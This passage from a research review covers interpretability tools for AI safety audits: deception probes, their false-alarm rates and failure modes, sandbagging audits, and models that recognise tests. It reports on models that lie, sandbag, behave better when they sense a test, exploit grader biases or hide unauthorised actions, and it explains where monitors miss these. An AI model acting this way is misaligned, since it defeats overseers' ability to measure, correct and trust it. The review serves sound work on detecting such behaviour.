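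Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) partly tests causation by changing how models are pretrained. In models with 60 million parameters, a pretraining method designed to avoid sharp solutions made checkpoints less sensitive to later fine-tuning, as did a higher peak learning rate.

The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero at the end of each of their small pretraining runs, but the models trained on more text still proved more fragile. All these experiments measured general ability, so they don't show whether safe behaviour becomes fragile in the same way.

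An inspector can estimate sharpness from a single checkpoint, without fine-tuning the model or knowing the outcome. The estimate can indicate a risk of damage from fine-tuning, but it can't predict the damage on its own, because that also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with a lower learning rate kept more of their general ability, even when they fitted the new data equally well.

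### What a series of checkpoints can establish

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see whether an internal change came before, with or after a change in behaviour, and whether it lasted. Several training runs can also show whether that order was specific to one seed. But many parts of a network change at once, so even a consistent order doesn't prove that one change caused another.

Research on induction heads shows how to get closer to identifying a cause. These attention heads continue repeated sequences: after "A B C A B", they find the earlier "A B" and predict "C". Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and others that measured how much a model benefits from a long context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. This measure changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just when induction heads formed.

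Ablating an induction head in the finished model would show only that the model now depends on it. To test whether the formation of these heads produced the ability, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the mechanism, which normally takes two. One-layer models then developed the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models developed it earlier. Inspecting a single checkpoint could not have provided this evidence.

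### Choosing a measure before the outcome

Barez and colleagues report that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warnings are retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to saved checkpoints. Early warnings are easier to find in hindsight, because many quantities drift during training and some will have moved before any given jump.

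Existing forecasts of when abilities will emerge rely mostly on behaviour. In one method the survey describes, researchers fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much sooner the ability appears with more fine-tuning data. They use this to predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

A fair test of an internal measure would set the measure and its warning threshold using some training runs, then apply both to new runs still in progress. The Pythia runs that never learned a task would be useful for a first check. If the measure also rises in those runs, it is not a reliable warning that the ability is about to appear.

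## Probes and lenses in safety audits

A safety audit has to establish whether a model is honest with its testers, as well as what it knows or can do, and researchers have built probes for that purpose. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research report one of the strongest results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their probe for Llama 3.3 70B separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly in four test scenarios, but they concluded that such probes are not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

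### A probe trained without any lies

The probe's training data contained no deception. Each example told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, then gave a true fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal. Each fact appeared with both instructions, so the hidden states could differ only because of the instruction. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each fact so that, at every token they kept, the model could still have turned the sentence into a falsehood. They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states after layer 22 of 80 and scored each new response by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.

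The probe was then tested on responses that Llama had written itself in four scenarios. In the first, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an illegal tip and has to report the trade to its manager. In the second, the manager asks directly about the tip. In the third, the model plays people with a reason to lie. In the fourth, the model is instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, by giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous science.

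| Scenario | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the trade | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Manager's follow-up question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Role-play | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The researchers set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of the model's responses to ordinary requests unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

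### How many alarms would be correct

Most of what a deployed model writes is presumably honest, which makes even a low rate of false alarms a problem. Let $b$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, $r$ the share of those that the probe catches, and $f$ the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses will include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones. A probe that detects 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, would be correct.

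| Share of responses that are deceptive | Correct flags, 1% false alarms | Correct flags, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

A probe can therefore look excellent in an audit, where the scenarios tempt the model to lie and deception is common, even if most of its flags are wrong in ordinary use. It would still help someone who can check the flagged responses another way, since they would have about 1,100 to read instead of 100,000. But a single flag would be poor evidence that the model had lied.

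The 1% false positive rate also applies only to ordinary requests. Apollo's probe gave honest responses in the test scenarios much higher scores than responses to ordinary requests, often above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to whether a scenario is related to deception. If a monitor in a setting like the trading scenario flagged 10% of honest responses, and one response in 1,000 was deceptive, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

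The catch rate also depended heavily on the layer. When the researchers read the model two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive responses in the two trading scenarios, although it could still tell them from honest ones fairly well. This can happen because AUROC compares responses within a scenario, while the threshold comes from ordinary requests. Suppose honest responses in a scenario score 2, deceptive ones score 5, and the threshold is 4, so the probe catches every deceptive response. If ordinary requests score higher at another layer and raise the threshold to 6, the probe catches none, but its AUROC is still 1, and an auditor who saw only the AUROC would not notice the difference.

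### Why Apollo was cautious

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it detects something other than deception. In one role-play, an employee who has exaggerated their part in a project admits it to the manager. The admission is honest, but the probe scored it as high as the most suspicious responses to ordinary requests. The researchers describe the probe as tracking something close to morality as well as honesty.

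Averaging over tokens caused a different kind of error. In another role-play, a student apologises for a late assignment and then invents a family emergency. The probe gave the invented part a high score and the apology a low one, so the average fell just short of the threshold.

The deception in these tests was also easy to spot without a probe. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading the full transcripts, and the tested model often stated its intention to deceive in its written reasoning. The researchers didn't run the probe on that reasoning, but the model had it in context when it produced the hidden states that the probe read. The results therefore can't show whether the probe would catch a model that hides its deception from a reader, which is when an auditor would need the probe most. The main figures also leave out responses that were hard to classify as honest or deceptive,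 including about a quarter of the trade reports.

Some evidence suggested that the probe could detect more than what was in the text. It could sometimes distinguish honest from deceptive responses on identical passages of standard wording, and in the trading scenarios it gave high scores before the model had written anything false.

### Lies that the probe has not met before

A monitor will probably encounter kinds of lie that its developers had no examples of. Researchers therefore train probes on one kind and test them on another, but the result can depend on incidental features the two share. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

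Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained to separate true from false statements could detect sycophantic lies. They trained the probes on five kinds of statements, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional characters. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions and collected cases in which it changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to have a doctorate. On these lies, the probes' AUROC was around 0.55, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

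In a related comparison, probes for ordinary falsehoods scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained model but 0.62 in the version fine-tuned for chat. Someone who tested the probes only on the pretrained model would have overestimated how well they work on the chat version, which is the one people use.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of falsehood together, it did well on every kind. The hidden states evidently contain a direction that works for all of them. But this doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind it wasn't trained on. The researchers recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, but warn that the data may still not cover the next kind of deception.

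### What changes when the prompt stays the same

In many training sets for deception probes, the prompt reveals which responses are honest. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had language models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the sun circles the earth. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it, then scored both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

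They also tested whether probes can distinguish honesty from obedience. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 and require the answer in square brackets. They compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Answers after their own prompts | Answers after the same prompt | Obedience test |
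|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-plays | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Apollo's main probe went from fairly good to slightly worse than guessing when both answers followed the same prompt. Much of its earlier success had apparently come from the prompt. In the obedience test, it usually rated the correct answer as the more deceptive one.

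Part of this result depends on what counts as a lie. An actor playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone, and Apollo designed its probe to detect deception, not false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual belief as a lie, because it can mislead a user whatever the model's reason. The obedience test result is harder to attribute to the definition of a lie, because the model isn't playing a character in either answer and only one answer is false.

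The last probe in the table is the researchers' own. Its training included questions for which following the instructions meant giving a false answer, so they expected it to pass the obedience test. Its score of 0.976 in the character test is more impressive, because its training data included no such characters. They acknowledge that it might still fail because of misleading clues they haven't identified. Passing their tests for known misleading clues did not guarantee that a probe was tracking the truth. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

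### When the lie and the honest answer are the same sentence

A model that replies "I do not know the answer" to a question about something dangerous may be hiding what it knows, or it may really not know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied such replies in Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest responses from four open models. One of its datasets contains hazardous questions that a model denies being able to answer, although other tests have shown that it can.

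On this dataset, how well a probe ranked responses depended on the layer it read. The benchmark's own probe, trained on instructions much like Apollo's, had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe made the same way at the middle layer ranked them well. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, the middle-layer probe caught none of the lies.

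Even a good ranking here may be weak evidence that a probe detects lying, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any hidden states, would have scored 0.916. A probe could do just as well by recognising the words used in denials.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence. They first tried a direction based on role-play, calculated by subtracting the average hidden state of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. On Llama, it did no better than random directions.

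They then built a direction for knowledge itself. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and put the same scripted denial after each. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$v = \bar h_{\text{known}} - \bar h_{\text{unknowable}}$$

The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Since the replies were identical, they can't explain the separation. The questions may partly explain it, because a classifier that read only their text could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. A second, more closely matched set of questions gave similar results.

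The researchers also tried the stricter kind of threshold needed given Apollo's results, one that flags 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset. At that threshold, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

One response is to use different probes for different kinds of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which threats worry them and choose probes to match. The larger figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after seeing the results, as also happens when picking the best of many layers. It is also most relevant to auditors who already know what kind of deception to expect.

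### An audit in which the answers were known

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which the auditors did not know what to expect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four auditors five models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, that a second team had prepared. Two of the models sandbagged, scoring lower on some tests than they could, and the other three did not. The organisers could be sure the two were underperforming because a secret password in the prompt raised those models' scores by at least ten percentage points.

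In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours. They could read the models' test transcripts, try different prompts, compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest, and run deception probes on the hidden states. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each honest model was.

They judged only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones of sandbagging. Calling every model honest would have given three correct verdicts.

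Taylor and colleagues blame this failure mainly on the auditors' heavy reliance on transcripts and prompting, not on the probes. The honest models had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, that made their transcripts look suspicious. The probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model across many of its tests and gave much better evidence than the transcripts did.

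But the probes also responded to the oddities. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the exercise, the deception probes had learned to separate true statements from false ones. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes of this kind had responded to negation, so double negatives may have confused these probes. The auditors also had trouble explaining the probe scores, finding suitable ordinary text to compare them with, and checking that the probes worked on these models. They therefore had no reliable way to tell the correct warning from the several false ones.

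After the exercise, the two teams tried other methods together, including probes trained on transcripts of models that had been told to sandbag. Some of these methods looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues do not count the results as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

### What one correct answer revealed

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They fine-tuned the models on correct answers to test questions. A single example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. They still judged only two of the five models correctly.

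The same training sometimes improved the honest models too. One worked example can show a model what kind of answer a test requires, so a higher score does not prove that the model was holding back. Unlearning researchers face the same problem when a model's missing answers return after further training.

For this reason, the AI Security Institute considers such training better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can train it on a few correct answers and test it again. The retest would not show whether the model had been sandbagging, which the institute thinks still matters because a model that sandbags may also deceive its users in other ways.

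The auditors also trained the models on one test and checked whether they improved on others. This often removed sandbagging on the other tests too, but it failed with models that underperformed only on selected tests. An auditor who saw no improvement in such a model might have wrongly cleared it.

The success of training on one example may not carry over to other cases. The method requires correct answers, which are hard to supply for open-ended tasks, and access to train the model, which outside testers often don't have. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. However, a model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in what it writes.

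### Models that recognise a test

A model can also mislead auditors by behaving better than usual when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's standard tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them, rather than to perfect safety. When Anthropic's interpretability team found a direction in the hidden states associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

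The Jacobian lens gives a more direct view by showing which words a hidden state generally makes a model likely to say. In the alignment tests reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the middle layers. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. An auditor who relied only on the model's behaviour would have overestimated its safety.

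The change has other possible explanations. The word "fake" might describe something in the scenario, such as a forged document, rather than the model's view of the whole scenario. Removing a direction also puts the model in a state that may never occur in normal use, where it might behave badly because its judgment is impaired. Removing random directions and testing the model on unrelated tasks, the usual controls for ablation, would help to rule out this impairment as the cause.

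Even if the explanation is right, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in real use may not be 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some of the tests, and the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if subtracting the direction caused some of the misbehaviour. The result is much better evidence that the original 0% was misleading than of what the true rate is.

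The lens also revealed the aims of two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with the models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to pick out such words from the many others that the lens shows at every layer and position.

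Another of Anthropic's tools describes hidden states in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct each hidden state from its description. Training rewarded both copies according to how closely the reconstruction matched the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

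The training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so a description could contain a false detail that does little harm to the reconstruction. A reader could not spot such a detail from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and the agents given the tool did better than those without it.

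### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Auditors may soon have to rely more on internal evidence because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads only text will miss more as this continues. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

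Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states. The team also investigates past unwanted behaviour, including attempts by AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its hidden states may help to reveal.
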